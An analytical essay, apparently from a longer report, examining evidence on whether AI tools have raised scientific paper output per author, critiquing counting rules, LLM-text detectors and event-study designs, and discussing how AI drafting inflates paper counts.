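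Li and colleagues divided authors into twenty groups by past output and found that inequality among continuing authors rose within every group. Differences within groups accounted for about nine-tenths of the growth in variance. For all active authors, both the variance and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose more from 2021 to 2025 than in any other four-year period since 2010. This is the best evidence in the data that something changed after 2021, since career progression works much the same way in every period.

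The 2,512 authors with more than four fractional papers in 2025 were 0.8% of active authors and had about 11% of the papers. In 2021, authors above the same threshold had about 7%. With average-sized teams, an author with four fractional papers has signed about nineteen papers in a year, and few people could do the main work on that many. Much of this group is probably supervisors with growing laboratories. Counting only first authors largely excludes supervisors, but authors with more than four papers still accounted for 70.6% of the rise in mean output. AI tools more plausibly helped these authors, who led five or more papers in a year, than authors who signed twenty.

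Prolific authors were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, however. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) counts ICLR submissions per author using an unusual rule that assigns each joint paper to the coauthor with the most submissions. By that rule, papers per author rose from 1.81 in 2021 to 1.83 in 2022 and 1.93 in 2023, and the fraction of authors with more than five submissions grew markedly in 2023. Authors submitted to the 2023 conference in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

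ICLR's figures for prolific authors will be harder to compare with earlier years starting with the 2027 conference. Its new rules limit each author to one submission with no eligible reviewer among its authors. This gives prolific authors a reason to submit fewer papers or to add an eligible reviewer as a coauthor, which would enlarge teams.

### Papers per professor

A much higher figure appears in debates about AI conferences. In *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) report that output in AI has doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 papers per person per year, over twice the rate in other parts of computer science. They extrapolate the trend and expect more than six papers a year by 2030. Li and colleagues, by contrast, put mean output at half a paper and falling slowly. Bingsheng He of the National University of Singapore is an author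 of both studies.

The figures differ because Chen and colleagues divide by professors. Their data come from CSRankings, a public dataset that lists computer science faculty and their papers at leading conferences. For AI, these include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS along with the main conferences on vision, language and web search. They divide the number of papers, about 21,400 in 2024, by the number of "effective faculties", counting a professor who works in n areas as 1/n in each. Students, postdocs and company researchers add papers to the numerator but are not counted in the denominator. At 4.5 papers each, that works out to fewer than 4,800 effective professors, while NeurIPS alone had 3,836 different first authors in 2024.

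A ratio of papers to professors can double just because laboratories grow. If a professor and three students write two papers a year, the score is 2. If the group later has seven students and writes four papers a year, the score is 4, but output per person is still 0.5 papers. The ratio also rises when companies publish more papers without a professor as an author, and when professors from other fields enter AI, because each counts as only a fraction of a person in AI while their AI papers count in full.

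Papers per professor is a reasonable measure of how much a laboratory head has to supervise, and Chen and colleagues use it to argue about pressure on the conference system. Its doubling is very weak evidence that AI tools have made researchers more productive, because most of the decade it covers came before ChatGPT and the ratio can't distinguish researchers working faster from laboratories having more researchers.

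### When two people share a name

Every count of authors relies on matching names to people, and mistakes in matching change output per author. If the same person appears as "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith", the analyst splits her papers between two authors, which lowers output per author. If the analyst mistakes two people called Wei Zhang for one, that author gets credit for both people's papers, which raises output per author.

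Merged names are the greater danger for a time series. Fanelli and Larivière point out that two scientists are more likely to share a name as the number of scientists grows, which creates a false upward trend in output. They guarded against this by studying only people with three initials, such as "Vleminckx-SGE". In a check of 50 random names, 47 belonged to a single researcher. They found that output stayed flat, and this error cannot be hiding a rise, since correcting it could only lower the later figures.

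Errors in matching names to people are a bigger problem for a finding that output has risen. Li and colleagues report that cleaning and linking names lowered their 2025 author count by 1.4%, which suggests that people with several spellings have little effect. The figure is less informative about people who share a name, because separating them would raise the count. If a common name covered ten researchers in 2021 and twenty in 2025, it would look like one very prolific continuing author whose output had doubled. Such errors would inflate the 41% and the growth at the top but leave the median unchanged, which is also the pattern in the data. Li and colleagues validated their identity matching on more than a thousand authors held back from training, so these errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase. An analyst could check by repeating the comparison using only authors with ORCID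 identifiers or rare names. ICLR counts deserve more caution, since they identify authors by name alone.

In mathematics, sample size can greatly distort the number of highly prolific authors. Contaldi found 53 authors with more than five papers in September 2026, compared with 3 a year earlier. When he drew random samples from the 2026 papers to match the size of the 2025 set, the number fell to 8. Sampling also removes real output, because it discards about half of each author's papers, so the true growth is somewhere between the two comparisons.

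### Solo authors and mathematics in 2026

If an LLM does the work of a coauthor, teams may shrink before the number of papers grows. Suppose two researchers write one paper together this year, and next year one of them writes a paper alone with an LLM while the other leaves the field. Whole counting gives the remaining author one paper in both years. Fractional counting gives that author half a paper in the first year and one in the second, because one person now produces as many papers as two did before.

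Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, looked for such a shift in OpenAlex, using 126 million peer-reviewed papers for the main analysis. The share of papers with a single author had declined for decades. After ChatGPT's release, the decline slowed, stopped or reversed in 23 of 26 fields. The slope changed by about 1.7 percentage points a year in computer science but did not change in physics or chemistry. Newcomers don't account for the shift, since researchers who had previously written only with others also became more likely to publish alone. Recent solo authors covered a range of topics 23% narrower than joint authors did.

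The timing of the shift is doubtful. When Matsui restricted the data to journals and conferences that OpenAlex covered continuously from 2018 to 2024, the decline slowed but did not reverse, and OpenAlex changed its data sources around the end of 2021. Mathematics was one of the fields with a strong reversal in Matsui's data, but the date is different in arXiv data. Contaldi found that the solo share of mathematics papers there stayed flat at about 29% from January 2022 to November 2025, then climbed to 37.7% in September 2026. The shift is probably real, but for mathematics the arXiv date is more credible, and it coincides with the arrival of coding agents rather than chatbots.

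The same arXiv records allow a decomposition that covers 2026. Contaldi uses logarithms, as Li and colleagues do, to split the third of the growth in mathematics papers that did not come from additional authors. Between September 2025 and September 2026, more papers per author accounted for 18% of the total growth, and a drop in team size from 2.33 to 2.09 people accounted for 15%. Together they make up the change in fractional output, which rose 27%, from 0.48 to 0.61 papers per active author.

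Nee and colleagues counted mathematics authors over eight-month windows and included papers with a computer science label. Dividing their papers by their authors gives the mean fractional output for each year:

| January–August | Papers | Authors | Fractional output per author | Share of solo papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27,703 | 44,432 | 0.62 | 26.7% |
| 2024 | 30,146 | 47,993 | 0.63 | 26.2% |
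| 2025 | 31,613 | 50,302 | 0.63 | 26.7% |
| 2026 | 42,236 | 58,930 | 0.72 | 30.9% |

Output per author was flat for three years and then rose 14% in one year. On these figures, author growth accounted for about 55% of the increase in papers in 2026, a smaller share than in Contaldi's one-month count. Part of the difference must come from the longer window. Most mathematicians don't post a paper every month, so someone who speeds up is likely to appear as an extra author in a one-month count and as a more productive author in an eight-month count. A longer window therefore raises the share attributed to individual output, and a full year would probably raise it further.

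Most of this rise is too widely spread to come from a few heavy users, but the number of heavy users did grow. The share of author names with at least five papers in eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%. Among those names, 267 had no mathematics papers in the same months of the two previous years, compared with 90 in 2025. Nee and colleagues treat identical names as one person, so some of these names may each represent several people, and others may belong to established researchers who changed the spelling of their names.

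Neither study counts authors of computer science papers, and Li and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2025, so the corresponding figure for machine learning in 2026 is missing. It could be calculated from arXiv's records. The copy that Li and colleagues used, dated July 18, 2026, already contains the first half of the year, so January to June 2026 can be compared with the same months of earlier years. Later records would extend the comparison to September, the last month before the cap on submissions. Contaldi's count of cs.LG papers for January to September rose 25.3%. If the number of authors also rose by 25%, fractional output per author did not change. If it rose by only 15%, output per author grew by 9%, which would be the first clear gain in more than a decade.

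## Estimating how much AI use raises an author's output

A rise in output per machine learning researcher wouldn't by itself show that AI tools caused it. Testing that requires comparing researchers who use the tools with researchers who don't, but public records don't list the users, and authors rarely disclose their use. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked 200 random computer science preprints from February 2024 for *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* and found only two that disclosed LLM help with the writing. Most studies therefore infer AI use from the words in the papers.

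### Inferring AI use from word frequencies

LLMs use some words far more often than human authors do. In computer science abstracts, "realm", "intricate", "showcasing" and "pivotal" were rare from 2010 to 2022 and surged in 2023. Word frequencies across thousands of papers therefore give a fair estimate of how much of the text came from an LLM, though one such word doesn't prove that a particular paper used one.

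To estimate the share of LLM text in newer papers, Liang and colleagues measure how often each word occurs in papers from before ChatGPT. They then have an LLM reduce paragraphs from those papers to outlines and write new paragraphs from the outlines, which gives the word frequencies of LLM text. Suppose a word occurs in 2% of human sentences, 12% of LLM sentences and 4% of the sentences in new papers. If α is the share of LLM sentences in the new papers, then 4 = 2(1 − α) + 12α, so α is 0.2. The actual method uses the whole vocabulary and picks the α that makes the observed text most probable.

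On test sets with a known share of LLM text, the estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. The estimate for computer science abstracts from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, was 2.4%, roughly the false positive rate. Proofreading a text with an LLM raised the estimate by only about one percentage point, so the method mostly detects heavier rewriting.

The weak point of estimates based on artificial LLM text is that its vocabulary depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that two such studies put the LLM share of the same computer science abstracts, from early 2024, at 35% and 18%. Their own method uses only the change in word frequencies over time. In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", while the trend from 2018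 to 2022 predicted 33%. The gap of 17 points is a minimum for LLM use because it misses LLM-edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Only the other 67% of abstracts could gain the word, so the minimum rises to 17 out of 67, or 25%. They repeat this with large sets of marker words, chosen so that nearly every LLM-edited text contains at least one. The minimum then comes close to the true share, and in simulations it was within two points.

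All these methods assume that human vocabulary would otherwise have followed its earlier trends. People may since have picked up the words that LLMs overuse, or started to avoid them, so the estimates become less certain every year.

### How common LLM-assisted writing is

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* estimates the LLM-generated share of non-review computer science papers from 2025 at 18.9% with a word-frequency method and 23.3% with Pangram, a commercial detector. The 2023 estimates were 6.2% and 2.7%. All of these estimates are based only on titles and abstracts.

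| Texts | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts, share of sentences | September 2024 | 22.5% | Liang and colleagues |
| Computer science papers other than reviews | 2025 | 18.9% or 23.3% | *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* |
| Computer science reviews | 2025 | 28.2% or 43.3% | *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* |
| Biomedical abstracts with any LLM help | December 2025 | 68% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
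| Full biomedical papers with any LLM help | December 2025 | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |

These figures don't form a trend. LLM use in computer science is very unlikely to have stalled or fallen after September 2024, as the rows would imply if read in order. The 2025 word-frequency figure is lower partly because it is based only on adjectives and corrected for false alarms. The biomedical figures are higher partly because they count assisted abstracts rather than assisted sentences. If an LLM rewrote one in five sentences of an abstract, Holzwarth and colleagues would count the whole abstract as assisted, while Liang and colleagues would count only a fifth of its sentences.

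Liang and colleagues found that LLM use grew faster in computer science than in any other field they studied, including biology. Most computer science papers from late 2025 therefore probably contain some LLM-assisted text, even though the direct estimates are much lower. This complicates comparisons between users and non-users, since few non-users may be left.

### What word frequencies miss

A detector of this kind responds to prose that an LLM drafted or rewrote. If a researcher has an LLM write the training code, fix the data pipeline and suggest the next experiment, but writes the paper alone, the abstract will look like any other human-written abstract.

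Within papers, signs of LLM use are strongest in the sections furthest from the experiments. Holzwarth and colleagues compared biomedical passages of equal length from December 2025 and found LLM help in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. Liang and colleagues found less LLM text in the methods and experiments sections of computer science papers than in their abstracts and introductions.

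Detecting AI use from prose misses its use in coding, which matters more in machine learning than in most fields because so much of the work is programming. A researcher who relies on a coding agent but writes unaided is counted as a non-user, so if the agent raises their output, the measured gap between detected users and everyone else shrinks. But people whose prose shows signs of an LLM probably use one for code too, which widens the gap. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026) describe both effects in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* and conclude that they cannot separate the two with their data.

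### A gain of 36% on arXiv

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025, estimates how authors' output changed once they began to use LLMs. It uses 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024, of which 1.2 million are from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, a repository for social science and law. The main analysis follows the monthly output of 168,553 authors from 2022 on, about two-thirds of them on arXiv.

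The detector compares abstracts from before 2023 with versions that GPT-3.5 rewrote, and gives each new abstract a score. An author's adoption date is the month of their first paper whose abstract scores above a set threshold. From then on the author counts as an LLM user, even if their later abstracts score below the threshold.

The study then compares adopters with non-adopters month by month before and after the adoption date, a method called an event study. The non-adopters' output provides an estimate of how the adopters' output would have changed without AI. If adopters go from 0.20 to 0.30 papers a month while similar non-adopters go from 0.20 to 0.22, output grows by a factor of 1.5 for adopters and 1.1 for non-adopters. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 gives about 1.36, an estimated gain of about 36%.

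The estimated increases in output were 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Authors who probably find writing in English harder gained more. On bioRxiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 89.3%, compared with 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. On arXiv, the gains were 37.7% and 23.7%. One would expect this pattern if the chatbots of the time mainly sped up writing.

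None of these numbers describes machine learning researchers. The study excludes the core AI categories (cs.LG, cs.AI, cs.CL, cs.CV and cs.IR) so that the boom in AI research isn't mistaken for an effect of AI tools. Its data end in mid-2024, before coding agents spread. It also uses whole counting, which gives every coauthor full credit for a paper, so authors can raise their counts by joining more teams.

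### How the same method can find a gain that isn't there

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet raised a more basic objection in May 2026 in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. They argue that dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper makes output appear to rise even if LLMs have no effect on it.

Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p, whether or not its authors used an LLM. In a month with n papers, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3, the chance is 30% for one paper, 51% for two and 76% for four. An author's adoption date is therefore likely to fall in an unusually productive month.

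The lasting error comes from the event study's use of the month before the adoption date as its baseline. That month cannot contain a flagged paper, because otherwise the adoption date would be that month or earlier. Months without a flagged paper tend to have few papers or none, so the baseline tends to be low. Later months can contain flagged papers, so output returns to its usual level, and the return looks like a gain.

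The size of the false gain can be calculated if an author's papers arrive at random around a constant average of μ a month (a Poisson distribution) and an average share p of them are flagged. In a month with no flags, only unflagged papers are present, so expected output is μ(1 − p). In later months it is μ. The ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − p), and the event-study estimate is its natural logarithm, −ln(1 − p). With p = 0.3, the estimate is 0.357, an apparent gain of 43%. The false gain doesn't depend on μ, so it is the same for prolific and occasional authors.

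For an author who always averages half a paper a month, with p = 0.3, the expected figures are:

| Month | Expected papers | Apparent change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Month before the first flagged paper (baseline) | 0.35 | – |
| Month of the first flagged paper | 1.43 | +308% |
| Any later month | 0.50 | +43% |

The chart in *Science* left out the adoption month. Renault and colleagues ran the published code with that month included and found a sharp spike there, as the formula predicts. A better detector wouldn't remove the problem. Even if it flagged every LLM-assisted paper and no others, p would equal the share of papers that were LLM-assisted, and the false gain would still be −ln(1 − p).

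They also ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 authors over 30 months, with random output and no effect of LLMs. When the first flagged paper set the adoption date, the standard statistical test found a positive effect in 99.8% of the simulations. When they assigned the date at random, it did so in 4.9%, about the rate expected from a test at the 5% level.

Finally, they rebuilt the arXiv analysis and ran placebo tests, which repeat an analysis on data where the true effect must be zero. In each test they replaced either the detector or the period and kept the rule about the first flag.

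| What sets the adoption date | Average coefficient after adoption | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| LLM detector, January 2022 to June 2024 | 0.36 | 43% |
| Abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random flags | 0.30 | 35% |
| LLM detector, January 2020 to June 2022 | 0.11 | 12% |

Using the word "find" alone to date adoption gave a coefficient of 0.31, even though its presence in an abstract has nothing to do with LLMs. The last row has the lowest value because the detector flags few papers from before ChatGPT, which makes p small.

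Renault and colleagues argue that a rise in output after an author's first flagged paper is no evidence of an effect, because the rise would appear even if LLMs had none. They don't claim that LLMs leave researchers' output unchanged, and they don't estimate how much of the 36% is false.

### How much of the estimate survives

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, a reply dated August 3, 2026, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues accept that the false gain exists but dispute its size. They also question two of the placebos, the keywords and the random flags. If LLMs really did raise output after 2022, adopters would write more papers, and authors with more papers are more likely to be flagged by any method, even at random. The placebo groups would then contain too many real adopters and show some of the real effect. This is a fair point, and they did find adopters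 over-represented in those groups by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, but it doesn't apply to the simulation or to the data from before ChatGPT.

Their more useful point is that their detector flagged only 14.7% of papers, about half the rate p in the worked example, so the formula gives a false gain of 17% instead of 43%. The estimated gain was still larger with the detector than with random flags at the same rate, by 0.119 in logarithms, or about 13%. With a stricter threshold, which flagged only 5.4% of papers, the difference was 0.183, or 20%. Measured in logarithms, the 13% is less than two-fifths of the original 36%.

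They then tried four designs in which the depressed baseline month can't create a gain, and ran each on data from before ChatGPT as well:

| Design | Result | Before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Authors flagged in 2023: output in early 2024 against early 2022 | +17%, or +25% with the strict threshold | −0.9%, or 0.0% |
| Event study whose comparison group includes future adopters | +7% | No significant effect |
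| Output this quarter against detector scores last quarter | Positive | Negative, not significant |
| Flagging the highest-scoring against the lowest-scoring papers, at equal rates | 15% apart when flagging 0.2% of papers | No effect or negative |

The first design has no comparison group, so it counts anything that raised output between 2022 and 2024 as an effect of LLMs. The second gives the most conservative estimate, because its comparison group includes authors who later started using LLMs and may have gained from them. Kusumegi and colleagues reasonably treat its 7% estimate as a lower bound on the association.

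The third design provides weaker evidence than it appears to. The coefficient for the average detector score was +0.103 after ChatGPT and −0.086 before it, and the earlier estimate counts as "no effect" only because its margin of error is so wide. In the fourth design, the detector's score is somewhat informative about output, but the clearest result comes from the most extreme 0.2% of papers.

All four designs address the timing error, but none addresses self-selection. A researcher with three half-finished papers has more reason to try an LLM than one with nothing to write up, and would have published more even without it. Kusumegi and colleagues say they make no causal claim.

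The evidence therefore supports a positive association between AI use and output, probably 7% to 25%, for authors outside AI in the early chatbot years. An effect of that size would be hard to detect in a field's average. If half of all authors took up LLMs and each gained 13%, mean output would rise by 6.5%, and many newcomers with one paper each could easily hide that rise. Even a 25% effect would explain only part of the 41% rise among continuing authors in computer science.

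### Other studies of adoption

Filimonovic and colleagues report far larger gains for social and behavioural scientists. Those who wrote with LLM assistance published 19% more peer-reviewed articles than comparable authors in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. These figures come from the October 23, 2026 version of the study, which first appeared in 2025 under a different title, so older quotations may give other numbers.

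The analysis starts from 65 words known as signs of LLM text and keeps the twelve whose frequency at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. It counts an author as an LLM-assisted writer if these words make up a larger share of their titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. It then pairs 53,709 such authors with as many others who had similar publication records before 2023 and compares the two groups' yearly output.

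All authors share one starting date, the release of ChatGPT, so there is no dip in output in the month before a first flag. But the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n still applies to how authors are classified. The marker words were rare before 2023, so many authors had none in their earlier abstracts. A single marker in any later paper is enough to classify these authors as LLM-assisted writers, and authors with more papers have more chances to use one.

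This bias could be large. Suppose LLMs have no effect, authors average 1.9 papers over the three years, and each paper has a 30% chance of containing a marker. Among authors with no earlier markers who publish at all, those classified as "writers" would average 2.6 papers and the rest 1.8, a false gain of 46%. Markers also became more common every year, so papers from 2025 had the most influence on who counted as a writer. That would inflate the 2025 estimate most, and the reported gains do grow over time.

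The real bias may be much smaller, since the link between output and classification is weaker for authors who had used some of the words before. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that authors who publish more have more text to classify, which may push their estimate upward. As a check, they classified authors by their solo papers alone and still found a gain of 52% in 2025. This only weakens the link, because people who publish more also tend to write more solo papers.

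In a result relevant to machine learning, they found a 2025 gain of 97% for authors in programming-heavy subfields and 62% for those in writing-heavy ones. The first group had only 2,122 authors, so the difference is tentative, but it suggests that the measured gains come from more than faster writing.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, used a measure that is less vulnerable to this objection. From more than two million biomedical papers, they selected scientists who published in both 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, then compared changes in each scientist's share of AI-generated sentences and number of papers. The share doesn't automatically rise when an author writes more, and the measure doesn't rely on a single paper to date adoption. The association was positive but modest. A rise in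 AI share ten percentage points larger than others' was associated with about a quarter of a paper more for first authors and a third of a paper more for corresponding authors. Average output fell slightly over the period, perhaps because the pandemic's boost to publishing had ended. Self-selection is a problem here too.

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?*, estimate the effect of LLMs on submissions without classifying authors. Their data are more than 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2016 to August 2025 on four servers, including arXiv and bioRxiv. They fit a straight line to monthly submissions, letting its level and slope change in June 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and again in November 2022, when it released ChatGPT. The model also includes a term for the pandemic. They conclude that LLMs sped up submissions and revisions.

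The timing rule can't distort this result, because the dates come from OpenAI, not from the papers. But fitting a straight line is a problem, because arXiv submissions have long grown by a percentage each year, so their number curves upward. If submissions grow by exactly 10% a year, a line fitted to the first seven years falls 11% short of the true count three years later. The regression can then show an acceleration after November 2022 even if the growth rate never changed. Fitting the logarithm of submissions would avoid this. Even then, the result would be about the number of papers, which also depends on how many people write them.

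### What a sound design would need

A better study would measure AI use from sources outside the papers, such as subscription records, usage logs or surveys. It would fix each person's status as an AI user before counting their output, and it would divide credit among coauthors. Most importantly, access to AI would have to vary for reasons unrelated to how much a researcher was about to publish.

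Randomising access to AI tools would directly estimate their effect on an author's output. A group of universities could offer a coding agent to a random half of the volunteers and count everyone's papers a year or two later. The comparison should include people who received the tool but never used it, because dropping them would bring back self-selection.

A trial measuring how much an AI tool raises paper output would have to be large. Suppose researchers average two papers a year and the tool raises this by 10%. If paper counts followed a Poisson distribution, a one-year trial would need about 820 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Real output varies more, since a few authors write a great deal. With three times the variance, each group would need about 2,500 people.

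Coauthors complicate the comparison, because a researcher without the tool may benefit from a colleague who has it. When Filimonovic and colleagues removed comparison authors who had ever published with an LLM-assisted writer, their estimate for 2025 rose from 72% to 88%, though the remaining authors may also differ in other ways. Randomly assigning whole laboratories would limit this spillover between colleagues but would require even more people.

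By late 2026, few machine learning researchers would agree to work without AI for a year. METR had this difficulty with its second experiment on programmers. A realistic trial would instead compare a stronger tool with a weaker one, or a large usage budget with a small one. It would measure the effect of additional AI, which is arguably more useful to know now than the effect of having AI at all.

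The alternative is to use an outside change that gives some researchers access to AI earlier than others. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* does this for reading. It compares visits to arXiv from Bing and from Google after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, and finds that Bing users opened books 26% more often. A similar study of output would need a tool that reached some universities or countries first and changed what researchers there did. National restrictions on ChatGPT may not work for this, because Filimonovic and colleagues cite evidence that these restrictions have done little to stop scientists from using it.

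## How AI drafting adds papers without adding results

Even an ideal trial of AI tools would measure only how many more papers people produce with them, and faster writing can raise that number without speeding up experiments. How much more the number of papers grows than the amount of research depends on how researchers use the time they save.

### What cheaper writing does to the count

The most benign effect is that people finish writing sooner. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a researcher who spends 25% of each project on writing and starts using an AI tool that removes 80% of that time:

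| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one paper | 25 days | 5 days |
| All other work on it | 75 days | 75 days |
| Whole project | 100 days | 80 days |
| Papers in 400 working days | 4 | 5 |

The researcher finishes 25% more papers of the same kind. The extra paper contains real results, because 375 of the 400 days now go to research instead of 300. But the tool hasn't made any experiment faster, so even if writing took no time at all, output would rise to at most a third above its original level. The 25% gain happens once, and an analyst would be wrong to expect another 25% the following year.

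A researcher whose computing budget allows four large experiments a year gets only four sets of results, even if AI drafting leaves time to write a fifth paper. That time may then go into papers that need few or no new experiments.

Some of these papers report minor findings that would previously have gone unpublished. A laboratory might complete ten small studies a year and think only three are worth the four weeks each takes to write up. If an LLM cuts the writing to one week, seven may seem worth it, and the laboratory publishes more than twice as many papers without running an extra experiment. The four additional papers may have some use, since a published failure can save another group from repeating it, but the laboratory valued them less than the original three. If it also writes up a backlog from earlier years, its paper count will rise further for a year and then fall back.

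Authors can also split one study into several papers. Fractional counting corrects for growing teams but not for this. If three authors publish three experiments as one paper, each gets credit for a third of a paper, but if they publish each experiment separately, each gets credit for a whole one. While handling submissions to its 2026 conference, ICLR reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of the same paper without mentioning the others. This is possible without an LLM, but a model that can paraphrase a manuscript in minutes makes it easier. ICLR didn't say how many cases there were, so the effect on paper totals is unknown.

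In explaining its rules for 2027, ICLR warned that AI systems can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot verify the main claims. At the 2026 conference, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review for it, and about 40% of those had authors who had submitted more than one such paper. Of the submissions with no qualified author, ICLR rejected a quarter without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on its programme committee. This low acceptance rate is weak evidence about AI, because newcomers' papers probably fared worse before LLMs too, and the organisers said many papers in the group were excellent. It does mean that growth in this group adds many more submissions than accepted papers.

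AI drafting could increase the number of surveys and position papers the most, because the work they require is almost entirely reading, thinking and writing. If writing takes 80 of the 100 days a survey requires, the tool in the illustration cuts the total to 36 days, and the author can finish 2.8 times as many surveys in the same time. arXiv's 2025 rule on such papers keeps many of them out of its computer science count, but conferences still receive them.

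The organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write the text substantially themselves and then checked the submissions with the detector Pangram. It splits a paper into passages of roughly 250 to 350 words and reports the share of passages that look AI-generated. For comparison, the organisers ran it on samples from the track for datasets and evaluations, where authors have to build or test something:

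| Share of NeurIPS submissions | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers, every passage flagged | 8.2% | 28.2% |
| Dataset papers, every passage flagged | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Position papers, at least half of passages flagged | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Dataset papers, at least half of passages flagged | 5.6% | 43.7% |

Papers that appear to be written entirely by an LLM are far more common where no experiment is needed, which fits the illustration. But partial AI drafting spread quickly in both tracks. The exact percentages depend on the detection settings. When the organisers used passages of about 100 words, the share of 2026 position papers with every passage flagged fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. A flagged text may also contain an argument that the author worked out alone. The organisers objected that readers cannot tell whether it does, and they rejected 178 submissions outright, 18.4% of the total.

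### Whether the average paper contains less

If thin and sliced papers were a large part of the growth, the average paper should contain fewer results than it used to. James Brand looked for the opposite, a rise in results per paper thanks to AI, in his June 2026 blog post *Where is the acceleration of science?*, but his measurements are relevant to both questions.

Brand, an economist, used the metadata of nearly every arXiv paper from the past twenty years, the titles and abstracts of about 380,000 papers from 2015 to 2025, and the full text of about 70,000 papers drawn at random within selected categories each year. The full texts fall into three overlapping groups: mathematics and other theory, economics and finance, and cs.AI together with the natural sciences. He used OpenAI's coding agent Codex for much of the processing.

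| What Brand measured | What he found |
|---|---|
| Figures and tables per paper | No sign of an increase |
| Theorems, lemmas and similar results | Flat, both per paper and per 10,000 words |
| Share of papers that link to code or data | Rising, especially in computer science and natural science, with no break after ChatGPT |
| Similarity of abstracts | A long rise, with an abrupt jump in cs.CL after ChatGPT |
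| Errors in proofs | If anything, more frequent in 2025 than before |
| Papers per author, for authors on arXiv before 2020 | A sharp rise under whole counting, nearly flat under shared credit |

The flat averages for figures, tables and theorems don't support the idea that AI lets researchers fit more results into a paper, or the idea that arXiv is filling up with fragments. There could still be a modest number of fragments. If one paper in ten were a fragment with half the usual number of figures, the average would fall by only 5%, which nobody would notice because papers differ so much. LLMs also make it easy to produce another table from the same data, which would push the average up.

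The code links are a rough measure because Brand searched for the addresses of sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and a paper may link to someone else's software. He notes that such false hits matter little to the trend if their rate stays the same. He expected a visible jump and was surprised to find none. The size of the linked GitHub repositories varied too much to show a change in either direction.

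Brand converted each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and measured its distance from the centre of the 25 most similar abstracts of the previous month. The distances had been shrinking for years, and cs.AI abstracts became more alike after 2022, but the only abrupt change came in cs.CL, right after ChatGPT's release. Brand thinks that language researchers all turned to studying LLMs, which would make their abstracts similar whoever wrote them. Growth in the number of papers may explain some of the long decline. The 25 closest papers out of 5,000 are nearer than the 25 closest out of 1,000, so a growing category looks more uniform unless the sample stays the same size.

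Brand tested whether authors now run their proofs past an LLM before posting. Codex extracted theorems with their proofs from the theory papers, GPT-5.4 reviewed 4,800 of them, and GPT-5.5 reviewed a random subset again. If many authors were checking their proofs this way, the errors that a strong LLM can catch should be getting rarer, so an imperfect LLM judge is good enough for this test. Instead, these errors increased in 2025, and the increase included slips that an LLM could easily have fixed, such as algebra mistakes. Brand doubts that LLMs caused the slips and suspects that few authors were using LLMs to check their proofs.

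However, he didn't verify the flagged errors himself, and the comparison between years may not be fair. arXiv serves the latest version of a paper by default. If Codex downloaded those versions, researchers had years to correct the proofs in a 2019 paper but only months for a 2025 paper. Checking only first versions would remove this difference.

Brand also asked GPT-5.4 whether theorems had become more novel or more important, and it answered that they had not. He puts little trust in that answer. A second reader can confirm a gap in a proof, but judgments of importance depend on taste, and there is no reason to think that an LLM's taste matches that of researchers in a field.

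Brand's result for output per author depends on the counting rule, as Li and colleagues' result did. Output shows no trend among authors who were new to arXiv in a given year. The 41% rise that Li and colleagues found covered only continuing authors in computer science, a much narrower group than everyone who had posted in any field before 2020.

For machine learning, the main weakness is that the full-text groups leave out papers whose primary category is cs.LG, cs.CL or cs.CV, unless they were cross-listed in economics or finance. The groups do include cs.AI and the small statistics category for machine learning, but the figures, tables and code links in most machine learning papers were not counted. An analyst could run Brand's searches on a sample of cs.LG papers with fairly little effort, and this would be the most direct test of whether the field's papers contain less than they used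 to.

Brand's findings on theorems and proofs come from samples of text that run only to 2025, so they describe mathematics before a steep rise in disclosed AI use. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the share of mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed substantive AI use rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in a sample from the first twenty days of August. Authors may have become more willing to disclose it, but a rise that steep probably reflects more use as well.

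### Polished prose and weak papers

Readers who can't check an experiment may take careful writing as a sign of careful work. In an analysis separate from its estimate of output gains, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* reports that LLMs have made writing a poor guide to the quality of the work.

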